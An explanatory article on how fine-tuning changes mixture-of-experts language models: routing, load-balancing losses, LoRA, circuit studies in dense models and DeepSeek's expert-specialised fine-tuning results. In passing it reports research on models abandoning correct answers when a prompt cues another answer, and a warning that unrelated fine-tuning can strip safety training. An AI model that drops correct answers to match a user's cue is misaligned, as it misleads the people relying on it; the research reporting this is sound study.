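# Fine-tuning in mixture-of-experts models: reused experts, changed routing or new specialists

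## What a mixture-of-experts layer is and what fine-tuning can change in it

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which each input passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called "experts". The design is now common among the largest language models. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) names GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 among the frontier systems that use it. Developers train such a model in two stages. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on far less data, for example to follow instructions or do better at mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example inputs with their answers, while reinforcement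 learning rewards outputs that score well.

In dense models, where every token passes through all the weights of every layer, several studies found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms that pretraining had already built. An MoE model has more room to adapt, because tokens can go to different experts than before and an expert can learn a new function. This matters to anyone who wants to inspect, prune or edit a fine-tuned model, because a map of what each expert did before tuning may no longer be accurate.

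### From router scores to output

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own. The MoE design replaces the feed-forward network but leaves attention dense, so every token passes through the same attention weights, whichever experts it goes to afterwards. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes models that make this replacement at chosen intervals in the stack. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral 8x7B, which makes it in every block.

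A token reaches the MoE layer as a vector, $h$. The layer's router multiplies $h$ by a small matrix with one row for each expert, which gives every expert a score. This matrix is tiny beside the experts themselves. Top-k selection then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. The softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, supplies the gate weights. Each selected expert processes $h$, and the layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight and adds up the results:

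$$y = \sum_i g_i\, f_i(h)$$

Here $f_i$ is expert $i$, an ordinary feed-forward network, and $g_i$ is its gate weight, which is zero for every expert outside the top $k$. The block adds $y$ to its input vector and passes the sum to the next block. Each MoE layer selects experts separately for each token, so two neighbouring words can go through quite different sets of experts.

Models differ in which scores they apply the softmax to. Mixtral applies it only to the scores of the selected experts, so the gate weights sum to one and are called "renormalised". *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a fully open model that applies the softmax to the scores of all 64 experts and keeps the top eight values unchanged, so they sum to less than one. Raising an unselected expert's score therefore lowers the gate weights of the selected experts in OLMoE, but has no effect in Mixtral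 until that expert enters the selection.

This design lets developers make a model larger while keeping the computation per token modest. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them for any one token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) introduced the sparse layer for this purpose in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, using recurrent networks rather than transformers. They also noted that top-k selection makes the layer's output discontinuous, because when two experts' scores cross at the selection cutoff, one expert abruptly replaces the other. They did not find this to be a problem in practice, but it matters for fine-tuning because a very small change in scores can change which experts are selected.

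### Fine-grained and shared experts

Early open MoE models had a few large experts per layer (Mixtral has eight). Dai and colleagues argued that with so few, each expert has to hold unrelated kinds of knowledge. They proposed splitting each expert into several smaller ones and selecting proportionally more of them, which leaves the parameter count and the computation unchanged. With 16 experts and two selected, there are 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four and the router selects eight of the resulting 64, there are about 4.4 billion. Fine-grained experts have since become the usual choice. Kimi K2, for example, has 384 routed experts and selects eight of them per token, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026).

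Dai and colleagues also set some experts aside as shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. These are meant to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. It is unclear whether this helps. Muennighoff and colleagues found shared experts ineffective in their experiments and left them out of OLMoE, and Qwen3-235B-A22B has none either. In models that have shared experts, fine-tuning them can change the model's behaviour for all tokens without changing the routing.

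The name "expert" can mislead, because an expert may specialise in a type of token rather than a subject. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral used its experts in nearly the same proportions for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. The patterns they did see were closer to syntax. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did indentation. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the smaller experts in OLMoE specialised by both domain and vocabulary.

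### The load-balancing loss

Left alone, the router tends to favour a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that this imbalance reinforces itself, since the favoured experts train faster and the router then selects them even more. Developers usually counter it with a load-balancing loss, a penalty added to the training objective. The standard form comes from *Switch Transformers* (2021):

$$\text{loss} = \alpha \cdot N \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

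In this formula only, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average router probability for that expert, $N$ is the number of experts and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and perfectly even routing, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is one quarter, and the loss equals $\alpha$. If every token goes to one expert with full probability, the loss equals $4\alpha$. Training can act only on $P_i$, because $f_i$ comes from a yes-or-no selection and has no gradient (the signal by which training adjusts weights). The penalty therefore lowers the router's probabilities for the busiest experts. *Switch Transformers* and OLMoE both used an $\alpha$ of 0.01.

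The penalty is more awkward during fine-tuning, because a narrow task may need only a few experts and the penalty pushes its tokens to others. Li, Ye and colleagues varied $\alpha$ while fine-tuning three MoE models on mathematics and on intent classification. The average task score was 68.5% with no penalty, 68.1% at 0.0001, 64.6% at 0.01 and 58.6% at 0.1. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that switching the penalty off led to much weaker adaptation of the routing, although a value of 0.02 made training unstable. The two findings are compatible, since the first concerns task scores and the second how far the routing moved, and a model could learn a task while its routes hardly change. Anyone who compares routes before and after fine-tuning needs to know $\alpha$, because the penalty can move tokens for reasons unrelated to the task.

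Some developers avoid the penalty. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) proposes controlling the load directly, so that no extra gradient competes with the language-modelling objective. DeepSeek-V3 later adopted this method, which *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) describes as giving each expert a bias that influences the top-k selection. If the biases keep adjusting during fine-tuning, they become another source of routing changes.

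### What a developer can train

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. For an MoE model, this takes a lot of compute and memory, and it trains the experts unevenly. An expert gets no gradient from tokens that are not routed to it, so experts that receive few fine-tuning tokens learn little from the data. The router gets a gradient through the gate weights of the selected experts. As Shazeer and colleagues point out, that gradient also flows back through the router into the layers below. Training can therefore also change the routes by adjusting the attention layers.

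LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a very common method that trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learn an addition $BA$, so the layer uses $W_0 + BA$, usually with a constant scaling factor on $BA$. $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, can be as low as one or two. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins, and the developer can merge $BA$ into $W_0$ afterward. One of Mixtral's expert matrices, at 4,096 by 14,336, has about 59 million parameters, while a rank-8 addition to it has about 147,000, or a quarter of one percent. Hu and colleagues worked with dense models and adapted only the attention weights. With an MoE model, the developer has to decide whether to adapt attention, the experts, the router or some combination of these.

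Other fine-tuning methods work only on models with experts. In *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) train only the experts most relevant to a task and freeze the rest of the model, including the router, though tokens can still go to any expert.

### Reuse, rerouting and new specialisation

Fine-tuning with any method can have three kinds of outcome for a task's tokens. In *reuse*, the tokens keep going to the same experts, which keep their function but may perform it more strongly. In *rerouting*, the tokens go to different existing experts. In *new specialisation*, an expert acquires a new function.

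Reuse, rerouting and new specialisation can occur together. A model may reuse experts in its early layers and reroute tokens in its late ones, or replace two of a token's eight experts and keep the other six. Rerouting can also lead to new specialisation, because an expert that receives new tokens gets gradients from them and, over enough training steps, may come to process them in a new way.

An identity makes it possible to separate the contributions within a single layer. Write $g$, $f$ and $h$ for the gate weights, experts and input of the base model, and $g'$, $f'$ and $h'$ for those of the tuned model on the same token. The change in the layer's routed output is then exactly

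$$\Delta y = \underbrace{\sum_i (g'_i - g_i)\, f_i(h)}_{\text{change of route}} + \underbrace{\sum_i g'_i\,\bigl(f'_i(h) - f_i(h)\bigr)}_{\text{change of expert weights}} + \underbrace{\sum_i g'_i\,\bigl(f'_i(h') - f'_i(h)\bigr)}_{\text{change of input}}$$

When the terms are added up, everything cancels except the new output, $\sum g'_i f'_i(h')$, minus the old output, $\sum g_i f_i(h)$. These sums exclude shared experts, so any change in their output must be added separately. *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) uses a two-term version for the case where only the context differs and the weights stay the same.

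The route term covers more than the router. The new gate weights $g'$ come from the tuned router applied to the *tuned* input, so anything that alters the input can alter the route. Which terms can differ from zero depends on the part of the model that the developer trains:

| Part trained | Change of route | Change of expert weights | Change of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router only | every MoE layer | none | every MoE layer after the first |
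| Experts only | every MoE layer after the first | every MoE layer | every MoE layer after the first |
| Attention only | every MoE layer | none | every MoE layer |

The "experts only" row follows from the order of the layers. For a given text, nothing below the first MoE layer has changed, so its router receives the same input and selects the same experts. Those experts now produce different outputs, so every later router receives different inputs and can select different experts, even though its own weights are frozen.

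### A worked example

Suppose a layer has four experts, $k = 2$ and renormalised gates, and each expert outputs a single number (in Mixtral, it would be a vector of 4,096 numbers). In the base model the router scores are 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0, so the router selects experts 1 and 2, with gate weights of 0.622 and 0.378. Expert 1 outputs 1, expert 2 outputs 0.5, and expert 3 would output 0.6 if the router selected it. The layer's output is 0.622 × 1 + 0.378 × 0.5 = 0.811.

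Suppose a developer tunes only the attention layers. The router's matrix is unchanged, but the vector it multiplies is different, and the scores become 2.0, 1.4, 1.6 and 0. The layer now selects experts 1 and 3, with gate weights of 0.599 and 0.401. Assume for simplicity that the new input doesn't change any expert's output, so the input term is zero. The layer's output is then 0.599 × 1 + 0.401 × 0.6, or about 0.840.

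Half of the selected experts have changed, although the router itself is unchanged. A common measure of routing change is the top-k overlap, the share of a token's selected experts that is the same in both models. Here it is 50%, yet the output has moved by less than 4% because experts 2 and 3 happen to produce similar outputs. The overlap doesn't measure how much the swapped experts differ. If expert 3 had produced −0.5 instead of 0.6, the same swap would have cut the output from 0.811 to 0.398, and the overlap would still be 50%.

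Now suppose fine-tuning also changes the weights of expert 1, so that its output rises from 1 to 1.2. This adds 0.599 × 0.2, or 0.120, and brings the total to about 0.959. The weight change has roughly four times the effect of the reroute, but comparing this layer's routes would not reveal it. The size of the effect also doesn't show whether expert 1 is performing its old function more strongly, which is reuse, or has begun to respond to something new. To tell these apart, a researcher has to look at what the expert does across many inputs.

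The division between the terms is also partly a matter of convention, as Caruzzo and colleagues note about their own version. The identity above measures the weight change using the new gate weights. With the old ones, the same change in expert 1 would count for 0.124 instead of 0.120, and the route term would shrink by 0.004. The difference is trivial in this example, but it grows when the gate weights and the experts both change a lot. A statement such as "a third of the change came from routing" then means little unless the researcher also reports the order of the substitutions.

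## What fine-tuning was found to do in dense models

The idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has comes from studies of circuits in dense models. A circuit is a set of components and connections that performs a particular task. The components are often attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Researchers find a task's circuit in the base model, then check whether the same components still perform the task after fine-tuning.

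### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is where. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F", and so on) and ended with "Box F contains the", so the correct next word was "apple". Llama-7B got 66% of these right, compared with 14% for guessing. The team also tested three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B: Vicuna-7B, trained on user conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both trained on arithmetic. Goat's fine-tuning used LoRA, while FLoat's updated all the weights. Both arithmetic models scored 82%, even though arithmetic has no obvious connection to entity tracking.

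The team found the circuit by path patching. They ran Llama-7B on a normal prompt, but replaced the signal between two components with the signal from a scrambled prompt that had different boxes and objects. If the probability of the correct answer fell sharply, that path mattered. They started with the heads that act directly on the output and worked backwards through the heads that feed into them. This produced 90 heads in four groups, counting a head once for each token position where it acts. Dropping those that contributed less than 1% left 72. The middle groups compute the correct box's position in the list and pass it on, and the final group of 40 heads uses that position to retrieve the object.

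To test the circuit, the team kept these 72 heads, replaced the output of every other head with its average, and measured accuracy on 500 prompts. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. They then ran the same test in the tuned models, using the same 72 heads with no adjustment:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Llama-7B's 72 heads only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
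| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The old circuit therefore accounts for most of the performance of all three tuned models. In Goat and FLoat it scores higher than the full base model, but 9 to 10 points lower than the full tuned models, so those two must also be using other components.

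When the team searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each. They call these circuits approximate supersets of the original, although each contains only 54 of its 72 heads. The circuits also differ in size partly because path patching ranks heads without setting a cutoff, and the team chose to start from 200 candidates in the tuned models and 90 in Llama-7B. Goat's 175 heads score 77% when run alone in Llama-7B, which suggests at least some of the additional heads could already do this work before fine-tuning.

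In a last experiment, the team replaced the outputs of certain heads in Llama-7B with those of the same heads in a tuned model. Replacing only the object-fetching heads brought Llama-7B up to the level of Goat and FLoat. The team concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced the existing mechanism rather than building a different one, but noted that they had studied only one task.

### Thin changes over old abilities

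Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, had reached a similar conclusion with small models whose abilities they controlled. In their main experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. The fine-tuning strings often had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could keep counting *a* and add one. When pretraining had included very little counting of *b*, the model took this shortcut. The researchers call such a small addition to an old ability a "wrapper".

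Several tests supported this interpretation. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate (the size of each training step), pruning just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count *a*s. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, could still recover the number of *a*s. When retrained on the original task, the tuned models also regained the old ability faster than a comparison model could learn it.

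They repeated this last test with models that write children's stories, which they had fine-tuned to stop using plot twists. After 30 steps of retraining, 44% to 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on the fine-tuning method. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining reached 31%. The researchers warned that developers could likewise remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on something unrelated.

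These results depend on low learning rates, either a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At the higher of these rates, the probes recovered less of the old count when the old ability was useful only for the shortcut. The experiment also used a deliberately planted shortcut, so it shows that fine-tuning can leave an old ability nearly intact, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Later studies found more change

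Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argued that earlier studies saw little change because the base models in those studies could already do the tasks. They chose math problems that their own base models mostly failed. On addition and subtraction within 300, for example, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18% to 79%. At each checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection, or "edge", affects the output, and kept the top 5% as the circuit. The circuit's components mostly stayed the same, while its edges changed at two to three times the rate of the components.

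Part of that gap may follow from the definitions, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. Still, the edge changes are informative. When Wang and colleagues gave LoRA a higher rank in the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on the same task reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the higher rank. The largest of their three models, with 6.7 billion parameters, changed the most, which gives little reason to assume that circuits become more stable with size.

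Training a model to reason at length also seems to add components to its circuits. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added many attention heads to the circuits for competition mathematics, about half of them within the first 100 steps. In models distilled from a stronger reasoner, about two-thirds of the original heads stayed in the circuit, as did every feed-forward layer. Reinforcement learning added far fewer heads.

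It is less clear that the new heads do the reasoning. Switching some of them off in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the AIME 2024 competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, or one problem out of 30. Switching some off in the 7-billion-parameter version raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%. In the models that Park and colleagues trained with SFT, switching off about ten new heads lowered scores much more, often to nearly zero. But switching off heads from a trivia circuit also lowered the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to zero, so a score near zero doesn't by itself show that the heads switched off do the reasoning.

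Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B throughout SFT and found that attention circuits changed much more than feed-forward ones. This happened even on a task where the model started with over 85% accuracy, so Wang and colleagues' explanation can't be complete. Their measure adds up the changes in every edge's effect, which could inflate the figure for attention if attention has more edges. However, attention was also less stable when they compared circuits drawn from different samples of the same task, a measure without that weakness.

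*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), the most recent of these studies, again suggests that fine-tuning reuses what the base model already has. It examined why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of these switches. Most base models already followed cues in plain text. Fine-tuning a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, made it follow cues in chat format too.

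Gupta and colleagues then looked at the final reinforcement-learning stage, which strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after this stage. For cues that suggest an answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's behaviour 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. All these results are for multiple-choice questions, and the same heads played only a modest role in free-form answers.

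The 2024 conclusion therefore holds up reasonably well for abilities the base model already has, but less well for tasks it has to learn, where fine-tuning rewires connections and brings in new heads. None of these dense models has more than 70 billion parameters, which is small compared with frontier systems.

### Matching components between two models

These circuit comparisons match components by their layer and their position within it. Head 3 in layer 21 of Llama-7B corresponds to head 3 in layer 21 of Goat-7B because Goat's training started from Llama's weights and every head runs on every token in both models. Researchers can then ask whether the two heads do the same job. Moving a head's output from one model to the other, as Prakash and colleagues did, relies on this match most directly.

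In an MoE model, the match still works for attention heads but can fail for experts. For example, expert 37 in layer 10 still exists after fine-tuning, but the router may no longer select it for the relevant tokens. It then produces no output to move between models, and removing it changes nothing. A researcher can conclude from this that the expert has left the circuit, but not whether it lost its old function or stayed the same while the router sent the tokens elsewhere.

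A connection between experts is less likely to survive fine-tuning than either expert alone. If each expert in a circuit independently has a 90% chance of running again on the same token after fine-tuning, a connection between two experts survives 81% of the time and a path through four experts 66% of the time, even if no expert's weights have changed.

A researcher could avoid the problem by treating the whole MoE layer as one component, since the layer runs on every token, but this would hide most of the changes that matter. Park and colleagues used whole feed-forward layers as components, and all of them stayed in the circuit. An MoE layer with 256 experts could also stay in the circuit, even if fine-tuning had replaced all eight experts that a token used.

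The methods themselves also have a problem, even before any fine-tuning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, replaced selected experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B and tried to predict how the models' preference between two answers would shift. In Qwen, a gradient-based estimate was off by 0.055 on average (in logits, the raw scores behind the model's probabilities), and using four times as many gradient samples barely helped. When they forced later layers to keep their original experts, the error fell to 0.0002, even though the replacements still had 91% of their usual effect.

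Almost all of the error therefore came from later layers switching experts, which produces jumps that gradients don't capture. Wang and colleagues found their circuits with gradient-based scores, as did Park and colleagues, so their method may need changes before it works on an MoE model. Holding the choice of experts fixed makes gradients accurate again, but it also removes the rerouting that researchers studying fine-tuning would want to detect. Xu and colleagues tested only expert replacements at the last token of multiple-choice questions, so the size of the error in other settings is unknown.

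### Which dense findings could carry over

The entity-tracking result has a good chance of carrying over to MoE models, because its circuit consists entirely of attention heads. Prakash and colleagues left every feed-forward layer running in all their tests and made no claim about what those layers do. Anyone could repeat their experiment step by step on an MoE model.

The outcome might still be different in an MoE model. The object-fetching heads sit in layers 14 to 29 of Llama-7B, so they read vectors that many feed-forward layers have already changed. In an MoE model, rerouting in those lower layers would change what the heads receive. Attention heads can also affect routing. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that suppressing one attention head in a Qwen model cut the average gating probability of the top four experts by 54%. The faithfulness test suppresses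 most of a model's heads at once, so a low score in an MoE model could reflect disturbed routing rather than a new circuit. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with the experts held fixed. The results from Chen and colleagues are another reason for caution, because attention was the less stable part even in dense models.

Claims about feed-forward layers are harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models. Chen and colleagues suggest that these layers are stable because they have far more parameters than attention does. Experts' weights might be stable for the same reason, but the router can still send an expert's tokens elsewhere. Dense models have no router, so studies of them could not have measured the "change of route" term in the identity given earlier.

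Pruning, one of the tests behind the wrapper finding, may not work on an MoE model, where a small shift in router scores could act as the wrapper and leave no handful of neurons to prune. Jain and colleagues also retrained the model to see how fast an old ability returns, and probed the vectors that pass between blocks. Neither test requires matching any components, so both would work on an MoE model without changes.

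No published study appears to have traced a circuit in an MoE model before and after fine-tuning. The closest study is *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, which compares routing before and after further training on text enriched with Hebrew. In one Qwen model, the number of experts that mainly served one language fell, and 87 of 128 ended up serving Hebrew and English about equally. These counts show where tokens went, but not what the experts contributed to the answers. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of individual experts on answers, but in models whose weights they left unchanged.

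## Training only the most relevant experts: the DeepSeek experiment

Researchers can also test for reuse without tracing a circuit, by fine-tuning only the experts a task already uses, freezing the rest of the model and measuring how much it still learns. Wang and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (not the Wang and colleagues who studied circuits in dense models) did this in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (2024). Their method, expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT), performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning while training only about a tenth of the weights. This is evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing experts, but it is weakened by the fact that training randomly chosen experts worked almost as well on most tasks.

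The experiment used only DeepSeek-V2-Lite. According to *LightMoE* (2026), this model has 15.7 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token, and every layer except the first has 64 routed experts and two shared ones. The router selects six of the 64. As in OLMoE, the gate weights sum to less than one. Before the experiment, the team trained the base model to behave as an assistant, using a general alignment dataset with the math and code removed. They measured every gain against this checkpoint, the "untuned" model.

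### Which experts each task uses

The team chose six tasks. Two, math and Python coding, tested whether fine-tuning could improve abilities the model already had. The other four were narrower and less familiar: turning Chinese commands for home appliances into structured data, summarising Chinese customer-service calls, predicting court judgments from Chinese case descriptions, and translating Cherokee into English.

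The team first measured which experts each task used. For each expert, they added up its gate weights over a task's text and divided by the total for all experts. A small group of experts accounted for most of the total. The team then drew two separate samples from each task and compared the six most-used experts in every layer. Two samples from the same task shared nearly all six, while samples from different tasks shared almost none.

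Two random sets of six experts out of 64 would share 0.56 experts on average, so the overlap between different tasks was no more than expected by chance. Language alone can't explain the differences, since the three Chinese tasks also used different experts from one another. But the tasks also differed in format and vocabulary, and the probe can't separate those from the skills each task requires.

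Later measurements of the same model gave very different results. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Router Prior Bias* that the model's routing was close to uniform and nearly the same across domains. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Specialization* that different academic subjects mostly share the same top experts.

### How ESFT selects experts

ESFT starts with a small sample of the task's training data: 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 131,072 tokens in total. To check that this was enough, the team drew two such samples for each task and found that they largely agreed on the top six experts. ESFT then gives every routed expert in every layer a relevance score, for which the team proposed two formulas. The first, used in "ESFT-Gate", is the expert's average gate weight:

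$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{i,t}$$

The other, used in "ESFT-Token", is the expert's share of all selections:

$$r_i = \frac{n_i}{K\,T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the sample, $g_{i,t}$ is the gate weight of expert $i$ for token $t$, $n_i$ is the number of tokens that select expert $i$, and $K$ is the number of routed experts per token. An expert with a few very high gate weights can score well on the first formula, while the second counts every selection equally.

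In each layer, ESFT sorts the experts by score and takes them from the top until their scores add up to a threshold $p$:

$$\sum_{i \in E_s} R_i \ge p$$

$E_s$ is the selected set and $R_i$ is whichever score the developer chose. The team set $p$ to 0.1 for gate scores and 0.2 for selection ratios. The lower threshold doesn't necessarily select fewer experts, because gate weights sum to less than one, while selection ratios sum to one.

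Training then updates only the selected experts. The other routed experts, the shared experts, the attention layers, the embeddings and the router stay frozen.

As an example, take a layer with eight experts and $K = 2$, and a sample of ten tokens, which gives 20 selections:

| Expert | Tokens that select it | Selection ratio | Average gate weight when selected | Gate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
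| 1 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 1 each | 0.05 each | 0.20 | 0.02 each |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

With selection ratios and a threshold of 0.5, ESFT takes expert 1 (0.35) and then expert 2, which brings the sum to 0.60. With gate scores and a threshold of 0.3, it takes expert 1 (0.21) and then expert 3, which brings the sum to 0.39. Expert 3 handles fewer tokens than expert 2 but contributes more to the output for the tokens it handles. In the first case, experts 1 and 2 handle 12 of the 20 selections, and the other eight go to frozen experts.

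In the real model, ESFT trained about 5% to 15% of the experts in most layers. Shi, Sadri and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertWeave*, counted the trained experts in ten of the models DeepSeek released. The average per layer ranged from 3.85 for translation, when ESFT chose experts by selection ratio, to 9.50 for appliance commands, when it chose them by gate score. No layer had more than 13 trained experts.

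These counts also indicate how concentrated the routing was. When experts are chosen by selection ratio, the trained experts must cover at least 20% of a task's selections in each layer. This would take 13 experts if the routing were perfectly even and two if it were as concentrated as possible, since each token is routed to six different experts and no expert can receive more than a sixth of the selections. The released models needed between 3.85 and 7.12 on average. The trained experts were therefore selected about two to three times as often as the average expert, and nearly four-fifths of the selections went to experts that ESFT had frozen.

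### Task scores and forgetting

The team compared ESFT with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which they applied at rank 8 to nearly all of the model's weight matrices. Each run lasted at most 500 steps, and half of its data came from the alignment dataset to limit forgetting. They scored appliance commands by the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference, and used GPT-4 to grade the summaries, judgments and translations.

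| Benchmark | Untuned | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ESFT-Gate | ESFT-Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 19.6 | 23.4 | 20.6 | 23.2 | 22.6 |
| GSM8K (math) | 55.9 | 66.4 | 58.9 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 42.1 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 43.3 | 41.5 |
| MBPP (code) | 44.6 | 42.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Appliance commands | 16.8 | 78.8 | 67.8 | 78.6 | 75.6 |
| Call summaries | 58.6 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
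| Court judgments | 17.1 | 47.0 | 39.7 | 49.1 | 45.7 |
| Cherokee translation | 14.5 | 38.4 | 23.1 | 35.2 | 36.2 |
| Average | 33.6 | 51.0 | 44.9 | 50.2 | 49.4 |

ESFT-Gate achieved 95% of the average gain from full fine-tuning, ESFT-Token 91% and LoRA 65%. On math, ESFT outperformed LoRA at every rank tested, up to 512. The appliance-command, court-judgment and translation tasks together account for 86% of ESFT-Gate's gain. Coding scores hardly improved with any method, so they provide little evidence about which experts a model needs to train.

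ESFT also caused less forgetting. On seven benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, the untuned model averaged 62.4. The average fell to 58.8 with full fine-tuning, 59.1 with LoRA, 60.6 with ESFT-Gate and 61.5 with ESFT-Token. The difference was larger when the team trained without the alignment data. ESFT-Token scored 62.3, almost the same as the untuned model, while LoRA fell to 55.0. Also without that data, full fine-tuning on the four specialised tasks lowered the average math and coding score from 40.5 to 31.5, while ESFT-Token lowered it only to 39.7.

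Some of this advantage may come from ESFT's lower learning rate rather than its choice of experts. The team searched for the best learning rate for each method, and the rate chosen for full fine-tuning was three times that of ESFT. Jain and colleagues found that small dense models keep more of their old abilities when fine-tuned at low learning rates. Running full fine-tuning at ESFT's rate would help separate the two explanations, but the published comparison includes only one rate per method.

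Shi and colleagues at Huawei tested two of the released models on different hardware and with different prompts. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 62.3% on GSM8K, a smaller gain than in the original study, and from 18.6% to 78.8% on appliance commands. This confirms that the released models work, although Shi and colleagues didn't repeat the training.

### Random experts and shared experts

To test whether ESFT's high score depended on which experts were trained, Wang and colleagues trained the same number in each layer but chose them at random. The average score fell by 2.8 points for ESFT-Token and 4.4 points for ESFT-Gate. They concluded that replacing the relevant experts "significantly harms model performance".

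Training random experts still produced most of the gain. ESFT-Token had raised the average by 15.8 points, and its random version kept about 82% of that gain. The random version of ESFT-Gate kept about 73% of its gain. The two random versions scored 46.6 and 45.8, respectively, both higher than LoRA's 44.9.

The team also tried training only the two shared experts in each layer, which can't be specific to any task. This raised the average to 47.4, with about a third as many trainable parameters as ESFT-Token. When the team also trained the attention layers, the router and the embeddings, but still no routed experts, the average reached 49.0, which is 0.4 points below ESFT-Token.

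Much of the difference between these settings comes from one task, as a separate column for Cherokee translation makes clear:

| What the team trained | Average of all eight | Cherokee translation | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.6 | 14.5 | 36.4 |
| All weights | 51.0 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Relevant experts (ESFT-Gate) | 50.2 | 35.2 | 52.4 |
| The same number of random experts | 45.8 | 14.8 | 50.2 |
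| Relevant experts (ESFT-Token) | 49.4 | 36.2 | 51.3 |
| The same number of random experts | 46.6 | 22.7 | 49.9 |
| Shared experts only | 47.4 | 26.0 | 50.4 |
| Shared experts, attention, router and embeddings | 49.0 | 29.5 | 51.8 |

Translation accounts for more than half of the total drop in scores in both random versions. On the other seven benchmarks, random experts kept 86% to 90% of the gain, and training the shared experts, attention, router and embeddings did slightly better than ESFT-Token. The choice of experts mattered a great deal for translation, where the random version of ESFT-Gate scored 14.8, almost the same as the untuned model, while standard ESFT-Gate scored 35.2 with the same number of trained experts.

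On appliance commands, by contrast, every setting in the study, including both sets of random experts, raised the score from the untuned model's 16.8 to at least 67.8. One plausible reason is that the model mainly had to learn an output format, which training many different parts of the network could achieve. If so, this gain is the least informative about experts, even though it is the largest in the study.

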